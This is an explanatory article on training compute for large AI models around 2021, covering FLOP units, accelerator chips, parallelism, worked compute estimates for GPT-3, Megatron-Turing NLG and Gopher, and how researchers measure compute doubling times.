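# Computing power and AI progress in 2021: chips, training costs and who could afford the largest models

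## What training compute is, and where it stood at the start of 2021

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. At the start of 2021, the models that needed the most were language models, which learn from huge quantities of text how to continue a passage. Training one of the largest used thousands of specialised chips for weeks.

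*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists compute, data and better algorithms as the three main inputs to progress in machine learning. Compute is the easiest of the three to quantify. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a short 2018 analysis by OpenAI, which later built GPT-3, gave that as its reason for tracking compute. It also argued for tracking the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because training compute was "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are".

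### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces any negative number with zero (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). People choose the number and type of layers, but training sets the weights, which make up nearly all of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters.

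During its main training, a language model is trained only to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often a whole short word or a fragment of a longer one. In GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), a token averages about 0.7 words. In the forward pass, the network processes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next token and computes an error. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error. It then moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. GPT-3 went through this cycle about 100,000 times, on batches that grew to 3.2 million tokens each.

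None of these operations is difficult, and the expense lies entirely in their number. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since the software has to work out the effect of the parameters and also of the intermediate results that the layers hand on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore count six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

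6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14×10^23 operations.

The count leaves out the attention operation, which Brown and colleagues estimate is usually less than a tenth of the network's total computation. It also covers only the final training run, although developers make many trial runs first. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts from 2021, warns that the full cost of a system can differ considerably from the cost of its final run.

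After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model needs only forward passes. This stage, called inference, takes little computation per answer, but the total adds up across users. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate by the chip designer Nvidia that inference makes up 80 to 90% of the machine-learning workload, so most of the world's AI chips were probably not training models at a given moment.

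### Units

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine performs it. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares FLOP to the distance of a journey, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle.

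Because totals in FLOP are so large, researchers in this period often used the petaFLOP/s-day, the work that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s gets through in one day. OpenAI likened it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time to give a quantity. Converting takes one multiplication:

1 petaFLOP/s-day = 10^15 × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64×10^19 FLOP

GPT-3: 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days × 8.64×10^19 ≈ 3.14×10^23 FLOP

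*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) estimates that an ordinary laptop would need about a year to perform one petaFLOP/s-day of computation, and so several millennia to train GPT-3. Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2021 at 442 petaFLOP/s, would have needed a little over a week.

The notation causes mistakes because authors write FLOPs, FLOPS and flops, sometimes for the quantity and sometimes for the speed. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, uses "FLOPs" for GPT-3's total and then, in the next sentence, for the speed of one chip. A reader who took the total for a speed would think OpenAI had a machine some 700,000 times as fast as Fugaku. The safest check is whether "per second" would make sense after the number.

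### Accelerators

An ordinary processor, or CPU, carries out long and varied chains of instructions, largely one after another. Training a network requires repeating the same multiplications and additions over enormous tables of numbers (matrices), and most of these operations do not depend on one another's results. An accelerator is a chip that is less versatile than a CPU but does this kind of arithmetic faster. *AI Chips*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, puts the gain over CPUs at tens to thousands of times, depending on the task and the chip.

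Two families of chips mattered in 2021. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made to draced three-dimensional images in video games, which takes mathematics similar to that of neural networks, and Nvidia sold versions for data centres. Its V100 trained GPT-3, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* names the A100 as its state-of-the-art chip in 2021. The other family was Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), designed for neural networks from the start. Jouppi and colleagues describe the first TPU as built around a grid of 256 by 256 small units, each able to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. Data moved across the grid in a wave, so the chip didn't have to go back to memory for every intermediate result. The control circuits took up 2% of the chip's area, far less than on a CPU or GPU. The first TPU could only run models that had already been trained. By 2021 Google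 was on its fourth generation and, as Patterson and colleagues report, also used TPUs for training, including for its chatbot Meena.

Accelerators also run faster when they use less precise numbers. A standard floating-point number takes up 32 bits, but neural networks can work with less precision. Lohn and Musser note that GPT-3 used 16-bit numbers, which need half the memory and allow faster calculation. A chip's top speed therefore depends on the number format. Nvidia advertised 19.5 teraFLOP/s (19.5×10^12 operations per second) for the A100 at 32 bits. Using a mix of formats, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, got 163 teraFLOP/s out of each A100, which was only 52% of the chip's peak for such work. That peak is about sixteen times the 32-bit one, so dividing a model's training compute by the wrong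 peak puts the estimated chip time off by the same factor.

### Why one chip is not enough

Memory is the first obstacle to training a model as large as GPT-3. At two bytes each, its parameters fill about 350 gigabytes, while the largest A100 held 80, and training has to store much more than the parameters. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), a model with 1.2 billion parameters fitted on one 32-gigabyte V100, but one with 8 billion needed eight. At that rate, GPT-3 would need well over a hundred V100s just to fit in memory.

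The second problem is time. Narayanan and colleagues calculate that training GPT-3 on a single V100 would take about 288 years, even if the memory problem were solved.

Engineers had three ways to divide the work, and the largest runs combined them:

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. The copies regularly pool their adjustments so that they stay identical.
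- Tensor parallelism cuts up individual layers, so that several chips share one matrix multiplication. The chips must exchange results constantly, and this works best inside one server, where the links are fastest.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips and passes the text along them as on an assembly line.

Each way of splitting training across chips loses some efficiency. In a pipeline, the later chips wait for the first text to reach them, and the earlier ones fall idle at the end of each batch. If the pipeline has p stages and the batch is split into m portions, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful time. With eight stages, the chips are idle for nearly half of the run if there are eight portions, and about a tenth if there are 64. A fast network between the chips matters almost as much as the chips themselves. With careful engineering, Narayanan and colleagues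 kept 3,072 A100s working on a trillion-parameter model at a combined 502 petaFLOP/s. A week at that speed would supply roughly as much compute as GPT-3's training used.

The number of chips OpenAI used for GPT-3 is less certain. Brown and colleagues say only that they used V100s on "part of" a cluster that Microsoft provided. *Astronomia ex machina* gives 10,000 chips and uses an assumed speed per chip to estimate a run of about 13 days. This account is plausible but second-hand.

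### GPT-3 as the reference point

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. In March 2021, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) still described it as the largest known dense language model, over 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.5 trillion parameters by early 2021, but it was a mixture-of-experts model, and Patterson and colleagues note that it activated only 0.1% of them per token, so its parameter count is a poor guide to its compute.

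GPT-3 was less of an outlier in compute than in size. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that it took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that played the board game Go. The use of so much compute on general text was new, and so were the results.

Earlier language models usually needed further training for each task, with thousands of labelled examples or more. GPT-3 could often do a task from an instruction and a few dozen examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning. To measure the effect of scale, they trained eight models of different sizes on the same 300 billion tokens. In one test, they asked people to distinguish short news articles written by each model from articles written by humans. Guessing would score 50%.

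| Model | Parameters | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 2.6 | 76% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 27.5 | 62% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 268 | 55% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3,640 | 52% |

The overall trend is clearly downward, although it is not perfectly regular (a 760-million-parameter model was easier to detect than a model half its size) and each figure is based on about 80 participants.

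Arithmetic improved more abruptly with model size. The full GPT-3 model got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right about half the time and anything harder less than 10% of the time. Memorisation does not explain the result, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one, which suggests some kind of calculation.

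GPT-3 was still weak at many tasks. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 71.8, against 89.0 for the best model with task-specific training. None of the eight GPT-3 models could spell a word backwards.

People concluded that more compute makes models more capable because Kaplan and colleagues had found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows (a scaling law), and GPT-3 stayed close to that curve when OpenAI extended it a hundredfold. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises discussions in which participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more text, and several expected still larger models to go further. But the curve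 was a fit to experiments, and Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues wrote in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) that no earlier theory could predict how steep it would be for a modern language model.

### Four quantities

A forecast needs four quantities: the compute per run, the number of chips, the cost, and the capability gained. Compute per run comes first because it determines how many chips must work for how long. At a given speed per chip, a run with ten times the compute needs ten times the chips or ten times the days. An organisation that cannot get enough chips, or cannot link them well enough to keep them busy, must do a smaller run.

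The chips used and the days they run determine the cost of training, whether the developer buys or rents the hardware, and that cost limits what anyone will attempt. Cost had already ruled out retraining GPT-3 after Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some of the test material in the training text. They instead estimated how much the overlap had affected the scores.

Cost in turn limits capability, because a developer must pay to train a larger model before learning what it can do. This limit could rise. OpenAI had pointed out in 2018 that companies already owned, or could afford, far more chips for inference than anyone was using for training, and that with enough economic incentive they could use those chips for much larger training runs.

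## How to estimate the compute behind a training run

Developers often leave a model's training compute out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from, or from the chips used and how long they ran. *Estimation* describes how Epoch AI, a research group, does this for its database of notable models. The group uses the first method when it has enough information, because working from the chips usually means guessing their utilisation (the share of their peak speed that they achieve).

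Microsoft and Nvidia published enough about Megatron-Turing NLG, the language model they announced in October 2021, to estimate its training compute by both methods. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) report in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* that the model has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. They also report how fast the chips ran.

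### Counting the operations

The formula is the one that gave GPT-3's total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Narayanan and colleagues show where the 6 comes from by going through a single layer of a transformer, the type of network that all these language models use. Inside the network, a list of h numbers represents each token, and h is the model's width. A layer has two parts:

- The attention part, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens, has four matrices of h × h weights, or 4h² in all.
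- The feed-forward part expands the list to 4h numbers and shrinks it again. That takes two matrices of 4h² weights each, or 8h².

A layer therefore has about 12h² weights. At two operations per weight, the forward pass takes 24h² operations for each token, and the backward pass takes twice that, or 48h². The total is 72h² operations per token, or six per weight.

The formula omits the step in which attention compares tokens with one another, because that step uses no weights. Including it would raise the estimate by a fraction of about s/(6h), where s is the number of tokens in a sequence and h is the model's width. Megatron-Turing has a width of 20,480 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the increase would be only about 1.7%. The omission matters more for narrow models and long sequences.

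The same reasoning gives a model's size when a developer publishes only its dimensions. Megatron-Turing has 105 layers, and 12 × 105 × 20,480² is about 528 billion, close to the stated 530 billion. Its training compute is then:

6 × 530 billion × 270 billion ≈ 8.6×10^23 FLOP

Researchers still use this rule. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to every model in the study so that software differences do not distort the comparison.

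### Counting the chips

The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

For Megatron-Turing nobody has to guess the utilisation. Smith and colleagues report that on 280 servers, with eight A100s each, every chip averaged 126 teraFLOP/s. The A100's peak for 16-bit numbers is 312 teraFLOP/s, so utilisation was 40%. A batch of 1,920 sequences took 60.1 seconds. The rest is arithmetic:

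1. Chips: 280 × 8 = 2,240
2. Tokens per batch: 1,920 × 2,048 ≈ 3.93 million
3. Batches: 270 billion ÷ 3.93 million ≈ 68,700
4. Time: 68,700 × 60.1 seconds ≈ 4.13 million seconds, or 48 days
5. Compute: 2,240 × 126×10^12 × 4.13×10^6 ≈ 1.17×10^24 FLOP

This is 36% more than the other method gave, far too much to put down to rounding.

### Why the two answers differ by a third

The difference comes from activation recomputation, a way of saving memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and for a model this large they would not all fit on the chips. The chips therefore keep only the results at certain points, such as the boundaries between layers, and run the forward pass a second time to recover the others. This adds two operations per parameter per token, raising the total from 6 to 8. The ratio of 8 to 6 is 1.33, and including the attention step, which the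 simple formula leaves out, brings it to 1.36.

We can check this explanation using Narayanan and colleagues' full formula for the operations in one batch, which includes recomputation. With Megatron-Turing's dimensions, the formula gives 1.69×10^19 operations. Dividing by 60.1 seconds and 2,240 chips gives 126 teraFLOP/s per chip, exactly the reported speed. Without recomputation, the result would have been about 94.

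Which total to use depends on the purpose. The higher figure counts all the work the chips did, so it determines how long the run takes and how much electricity it uses. The lower figure is better for comparing models, since repeating a calculation teaches a model nothing extra. Confusing the two leads to false conclusions. In *NVIDIA and Microsoft releases 530B parameter transformer*, an online discussion of the announcement, one commenter used the chips to estimate a total of 1.17×10^24 for Megatron-Turing. This was 3.72 times OpenAI's figure for GPT-3, which leaves out recomputation. Since Megatron-Turing has only three times GPT-3's parameters, compute seemed to be growing slightly faster than model size. Counting both models the same way gives a ratio of 2.7, as expected from three times the parameters and nine tenths of the tokens.

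The opposite mistake underestimates training time. Narayanan and colleagues calculate that 1,024 A100s running at 140 teraFLOP/s each could train GPT-3 in 34 days. They count 8 operations per parameter per token because their chips recompute activations during training, and the 140 teraFLOP/s includes that extra work. Using 6 in the same calculation would give 25 days.

Recomputation can make training faster. In tests on a model with 145 billion parameters, Narayanan and colleagues found that it cut speed by up to a third when batches were small. But it also freed memory for larger batches, which kept the pipeline busier and raised the top speed to as much as twice what they could reach without recomputation.

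### How the chips shared the model

Smith and colleagues count 20 bytes of memory per parameter during training. The weights take six bytes, because the chips keep both a 16-bit and a 32-bit copy. The gradients, which record how each weight should change, take another six. The remaining eight hold running averages that the training software uses to set the size of each change. For 530 billion parameters, this comes to 10.6 terabytes, enough to fill 133 of the largest A100s before the model processes any text.

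Each copy of Megatron-Turing occupied 280 chips, in 35 servers of eight. The servers formed a pipeline in which each held three of the model's 105 layers, and the eight chips in a server split each layer between them (tensor parallelism). This used about 38 gigabytes of memory per chip, which left around half of each chip's memory free for intermediate results.

The layout depends on the speed of the connections. Tensor parallelism needs the fast links inside a server, but pipeline parallelism can run over a slower network because each server only sends its results to the next stage. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of the two could halve the speed of training.

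The engineers used more chips by adding copies of the whole model and dividing each batch among them (data parallelism). Smith and colleagues timed three set-ups, and the last column applies their timings to all 270 billion tokens.

| Servers | A100s | Copies of the model | Seconds per batch | TeraFLOP/s per chip | Days for the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 126 | 48 |
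| 350 | 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 121 | 40 |
| 420 | 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 113 | 35 |

Using 50% more chips made training only 35% faster. Part of the shortfall comes from idle time in the pipeline. Each copy of the model processes 240 sequences per batch when there are eight copies, but only 160 when there are twelve. If the sequences go in one at a time, idle time rises from 14% of the useful time to 21%. Larger batches would reduce this idle share, but beyond a certain size they can make the model worse.

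The full run probably used the largest of these set-ups. According to an abstract for the developers' talk at the engineering conference @Scale, they trained the model with "over 3,000 A100 GPUs", and only the 420-server set-up has that many. The run would then have lasted about 35 days instead of 48. It must have taken somewhat longer, since the engineers started with batches of only 32 sequences and increased them over the first 12 billion tokens. Assuming the larger set-up hardly changes the estimate of compute, because the extra chips and the shorter time cancel out. Combining the chips from one set-up with the days from another would make the estimate wrong by up to half.

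### Working out Gopher's chips from its carbon footprint

Gopher is a language model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published in December 2021. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, report that training it caused net emissions of 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They also give the inputs to that figure, which makes it possible to work backwards to the number of chips:

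1. The data centre's electricity caused 0.33 tonnes per megawatt-hour: 380 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 1,152 MWh
2. Cooling and other overheads multiplied consumption by 1.08: 1,152 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1,066 MWh for the chips
3. Training took 920 hours: 1,066 ÷ 920 ≈ 1.16 megawatts
4. Each chip drew 283 watts: 1.16 million ÷ 283 ≈ 4,095 chips

The true number is almost certainly 4,096, a power of two, and Rae and colleagues confirm it in a table of training times. The same steps work for any model whose developer publishes the emissions but not the hardware.

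If the number of chips and the training time are known, the formula gives the utilisation. Gopher was trained on 4,096 TPUv3 chips for 920 hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 123 teraFLOP/s, so together they could have performed at most 1.67×10^24 operations in that time. Rae and colleagues report 6.31×10^23, so utilisation was 38%.

That total includes recomputation. The simple formula gives 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or 5.0×10^23, which implies a utilisation of 30%. Gopher is close to Megatron-Turing by both measures, although the two were trained on different chips with different software.

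Recomputation should have added a third to Gopher's total, but the reported figure is only 25% above the simple estimate, probably because some of Gopher's parameters need less computation than the simple formula assumes. Its 80 layers, with a width of 16,384, contain about 258 billion ordinary weights. Most of the other 22 billion are probably in the part that encodes the distances between tokens, and the chips don't have to reapply those weights for every token. Narayanan and colleagues' full formula, which uses only the model's dimensions, gives 6.3×10^23 operations.

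Rae and colleagues also measured how much of the chips' time each task took. The main matrix multiplications took 51%, recomputation 17%, waiting in the pipeline 9%, attention 8%, and communication between chips that shared layers 7%. Google links its TPUs with fast connections in "pods" of 1,024. Within a pod, DeepMind's engineers could divide the layers and the data without a pipeline, but the Gopher run was so large that it needed four pods, and they used a pipeline between them.

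The peak speed of a TPU is easy to get wrong because "a TPU v3" can mean one chip or a board with four. Lohn and Musser calculate that a TPU v3 needs 57 hours for one petaFLOP/s-day, which implies about 420 teraFLOP/s, a speed consistent with a board. Multiplying that speed by Gopher's 4,096 chips would overstate the compute used to train it by a factor of more than three.

### Guessing the utilisation

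Most developers do not report a speed. When Epoch AI analysed what had driven the growth of training compute, it had utilisation figures for only 22 of the models. Estimators therefore rely on rules of thumb. Sevilla and colleagues, in a 2022 guide to both methods, recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, though they say they are unsure what is best. Epoch AI now gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs. For an image model that OpenAI had trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, it assumed 30%:

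2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125×10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10^21 FLOP

Someone who knows only the model, the chips and the number of days can misjudge the compute by a factor of three. Narayanan and colleagues ran a model with Megatron-Turing's dimensions on 2,240 A100s using two kinds of software. Their own software, which combined the three kinds of parallelism, reached 159 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 51% of the peak. ZeRO-3, which spreads the memory load over the chips without dividing up the layers or forming a pipeline, reached 48, or 15%. Published test results are not a safe substitute for figures from the actual run. Smith and colleagues report 126 teraFLOP/s per chip on the same number of chips for the model they actually trained.

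Newer chips have not made this easier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for the main stage of training on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% on average when the slow periods after restarts are included. An estimate that assumed 40% would have been about twice the true figure. Like many recent reports, this one leaves recomputation out of its percentages, so they are not comparable with the 40% for Megatron-Turing, which would be 30% on the same basis.

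If a report gives the number of tokens each chip processed per second, you can calculate how much of the chip's peak speed was used instead of guessing. When Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, each A100 processed about 380 tokens a second. Multiplying by 6 × 65 billion gives 148 teraFLOP/s, or 47.5% of the peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), which also counts the attention step, puts the figure at 49.5%.

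Smaller details can affect the estimate as much as utilisation does. Epoch AI mentions a medical language model whose developers reported the chip and the training time but not the number format, which left its compute uncertain by a factor of four. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

Epoch AI gives each compute estimate in its database a range that it expects to contain the true value nine times out of ten. The range is within a factor of 3 for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and about 31 for a "speculative" one. An estimate can assume a utilisation of 30 to 50% and still count as "confident", so even confident estimates may not show which of two similar models used more compute.

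### Parameters and tokens that do not count

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens assumes that every parameter is used for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network sends each token to only one or a few of them. CSET's *Scaling AI* describes such a model as, in effect, several smaller specialised models joined together. For these models, the parameter count in the formula should include only the parameters that each token passes through.

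Several of the largest parameter counts of 2021 came from models of this kind, including Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion parameters. GLaM, which Google described in December 2021, had 1.2 trillion parameters but used only about 97 billion for each token. It trained on 600 billion tokens, so its compute was about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's. Counting all of its parameters would give 4.3×10^24 FLOP, which is twelve times too high. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The parameter count alone is not evidence that training Wu Dao 2.0 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3, or even as much.

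Token counts can mislead in the same way, because developers often collect more text than they use. Megatron-Turing was trained on 270 billion of the 339 billion tokens in its dataset. For Gopher, DeepMind collected about 2.35 trillion tokens and used 300 billion, so putting the full dataset size into the formula would make the estimate almost eight times too high.

An error of this kind probably explains why Epoch AI's database lists Google's FLAN at 2.0×10^24 FLOP but Google's LaMDA, which also has 137 billion parameters, at 3.6×10^23. The two should be close, since Google made FLAN by giving a version of LaMDA's base model some further training on written instructions. The FLAN paper describes a dataset of 2.49 trillion tokens, and 6 × 137 billion × 2.49 trillion is 2.0×10^24. The LaMDA paper reports using 1,024 TPUv3 chips for 57.7 days at 56.5% of their peak, which comes to 3.55×10^23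 FLOP, enough to process only about 430 billion tokens. The FLAN figure seems to have been calculated as if the model had been trained on the whole dataset, which would make it nearly six times too high.

### Machines and dates

Reports on a training run often describe the computer that hosted it, and readers may assume that the run used all of it. Lohn and Musser give 4,480 GPUs for Megatron-Turing, and VentureBeat's *Nvidia makes massive language model available to enterprises* (2021) reported that the model had trained on 560 servers. Both figures match the full size of Selene, the Nvidia supercomputer on which the model trained. Microsoft's original announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, describes Selene as 560 servers with eight GPUs each. But the largest set-up that the developers timed had 420 servers. Combining 4,480 GPUs with the 48 days calculated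 for 2,240 GPUs would double the estimate of compute and any cost estimate based on it.

Publication dates cause another problem, because a lab may publish a model long after training it. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and published it a year later. When the AI Index described GPT-3 as the largest known dense language model in March 2021, DeepMind had already finished training Gopher, which had 1.6 times as many parameters and used 1.6 times as much training compute. Models can also be published in a different order from the one in which they were trained. Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing two months before DeepMind published Gopher, but its training must have started after Gopher's ended, because its training text includes a copy of the web from January 2021.

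## How to measure the growth of training compute

Researchers can calculate how fast training compute is growing once they have compute estimates and dates for enough models. They usually express the rate as a doubling time, the time training compute takes to double. The doubling times they estimated between 2018 and early 2022 ranged from 3.4 months to more than two years.

These differences become enormous as growth compounds. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 200,000 if it doubles every 3.4 months, about 1,500 if it doubles every 5.7 months, 67 if it doubles every 9.9 months, and less than 6 if it doubles every two years.

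### Fitting a line

Steady growth multiplies compute by the same factor each year. On an ordinary graph this gives a curve on which the newest models dwarf all the others. Taking the logarithm turns the curve into a straight line, because a rise from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP then counts for as much as a rise from 10^23 to 10^24. Researchers fit the line that passes closest to all the points:

log10(compute) = a + b × (date in years)

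The slope b is the number of factors of ten gained per year. A doubling adds log10(2), or 0.301, so:

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 ÷ b

For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a growth rate of 5 times a year for the largest language models since 2020:

1. b = log10(5) = 0.699
2. 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 5.2 months

Converting a rounded slope into a doubling time is less reliable. Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.4 for the largest models and a doubling time of 9.9 months. A slope of exactly 0.4 gives a doubling time of 9.0 months, but slopes that round to 0.4 give anywhere from 8.0 to 10.3 months.

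Sevilla and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate how far chance could have moved the slope. Their software drew a new list of models at random from the original list, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. It then multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 and fitted the line again. It repeated this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the range around each doubling time. This range accounts for a small sample and rough estimates, but not for a biased choice of models.

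### Three answers

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from Amodei and Hernandez's 2018 analysis for OpenAI, which covered 15 systems. They chose well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough detail to estimate it. Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. That is 18.2 doublings in about 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. The post originally gave 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

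Amodei and Hernandez aimed to get each estimate right within a factor of 2 or 3. Errors of that size have little effect on the estimated doubling time over such a long rise. If the figure for AlphaGo Zero were wrong by a factor of 3, the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months.

In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added newer models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. By April 2021, a model would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute to be on the trend line.

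Lyzhov's conclusion depends heavily on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. If GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the record rose by 0.58 of a doubling in 31 months, or one doubling in about 53 months. If AlphaGo Zero used half as much as people thought, the doubling time falls to 20 months. Epoch AI's later table of training compute lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10^20 FLOP, some 300 times less than Lyzhov's comparison implies. With that figure, compute doubled every 3.5 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, almost exactly the rate that Lyzhov thought had ended. Epoch's figure may leave out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself, which took most of its compute.

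For their February 2022 study, Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems dating back to 1952. Each system had to learn from data, improve on earlier results and be notable, for example by having over 1,000 citations. The researchers used their own judgement of notability for systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations. They removed five systems that used far less compute than others of their time.

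They found three rates:

- From 1952 to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months, close to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
- From 2010 to 2022, the compute of ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months, with a range of 4.3 to 9.0.
- From late 2015, 16 "large-scale" models, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, formed a separate trend. They used about 100 times as much compute as ordinary models, but their compute doubled only every 9.9 months, with a range of 7.7 to 17.1.

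In September 2021, *Transformative AI and Compute* gave a doubling time of 6.2 months for training compute, based on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the gap between the doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months comes from the different periods they cover. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to only the systems in their dataset from OpenAI's period, they got 3.7 months, even though they had twice as many systems as OpenAI.

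| Systems in the fit | Period | Number | Doubling time in months (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) |
| All | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 62 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| All | Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
| Large-scale only | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 15 | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |

In the first three rows, growth over the whole period is slower than in either part because the two shorter trend lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5×10^19, twenty times lower. The later part of the dataset probably contains more small models, and a single line through all the systems is flatter because of this drop. The 5.7-month doubling time therefore partly reflects a change in which models the researchers included.

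The choice of systems also determines what a trend describes. Amodei and Hernandez picked systems that were expensive for their time, so their rate applies to the best-funded projects. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* points out that this rate implies little about future progress if progress depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher. The most expensive projects are the right ones to follow for estimating how many chips or how much money the largest run will need.

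Lyzhov tracked only record-setting models, and one unusual system can distort that trend for years. Sevilla and colleagues applied the same approach to models from 2016 to 2022 and reported contradictory doubling times. With AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master included, the doubling time is one year in their text but 8.5 months in their table. Without the two programs, it is 7.5 months in the table. They advise against fitting trends to records, because outliers dominate them.

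Growth also varied by type of model. In the same dataset, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for image models. For game-playing systems, the range was wide enough to include a decline. Language models grew faster partly because they started far behind. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, from 2024, estimates that compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017, doubling every 3.7 months. For the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out and language models caught up with the largest models of any kind. Anyone who extended the earlier language-model trend in 2021 would have wrongly assumed that this catch-up growth would continue.

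### Were the large-scale models a separate trend?

The 9.9-month figure depends on which models count as large-scale. Sevilla and colleagues say they first chose these by eye, then looked for a rule that would select roughly the same models. Under that rule, a model is large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. They list 13 models that could reasonably be classified either way, including Google's Switch Transformer and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E.

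To test the split, they lowered the cut-off:

| Cut-off (standard deviations) | Large-scale models | Doubling time in months (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) |

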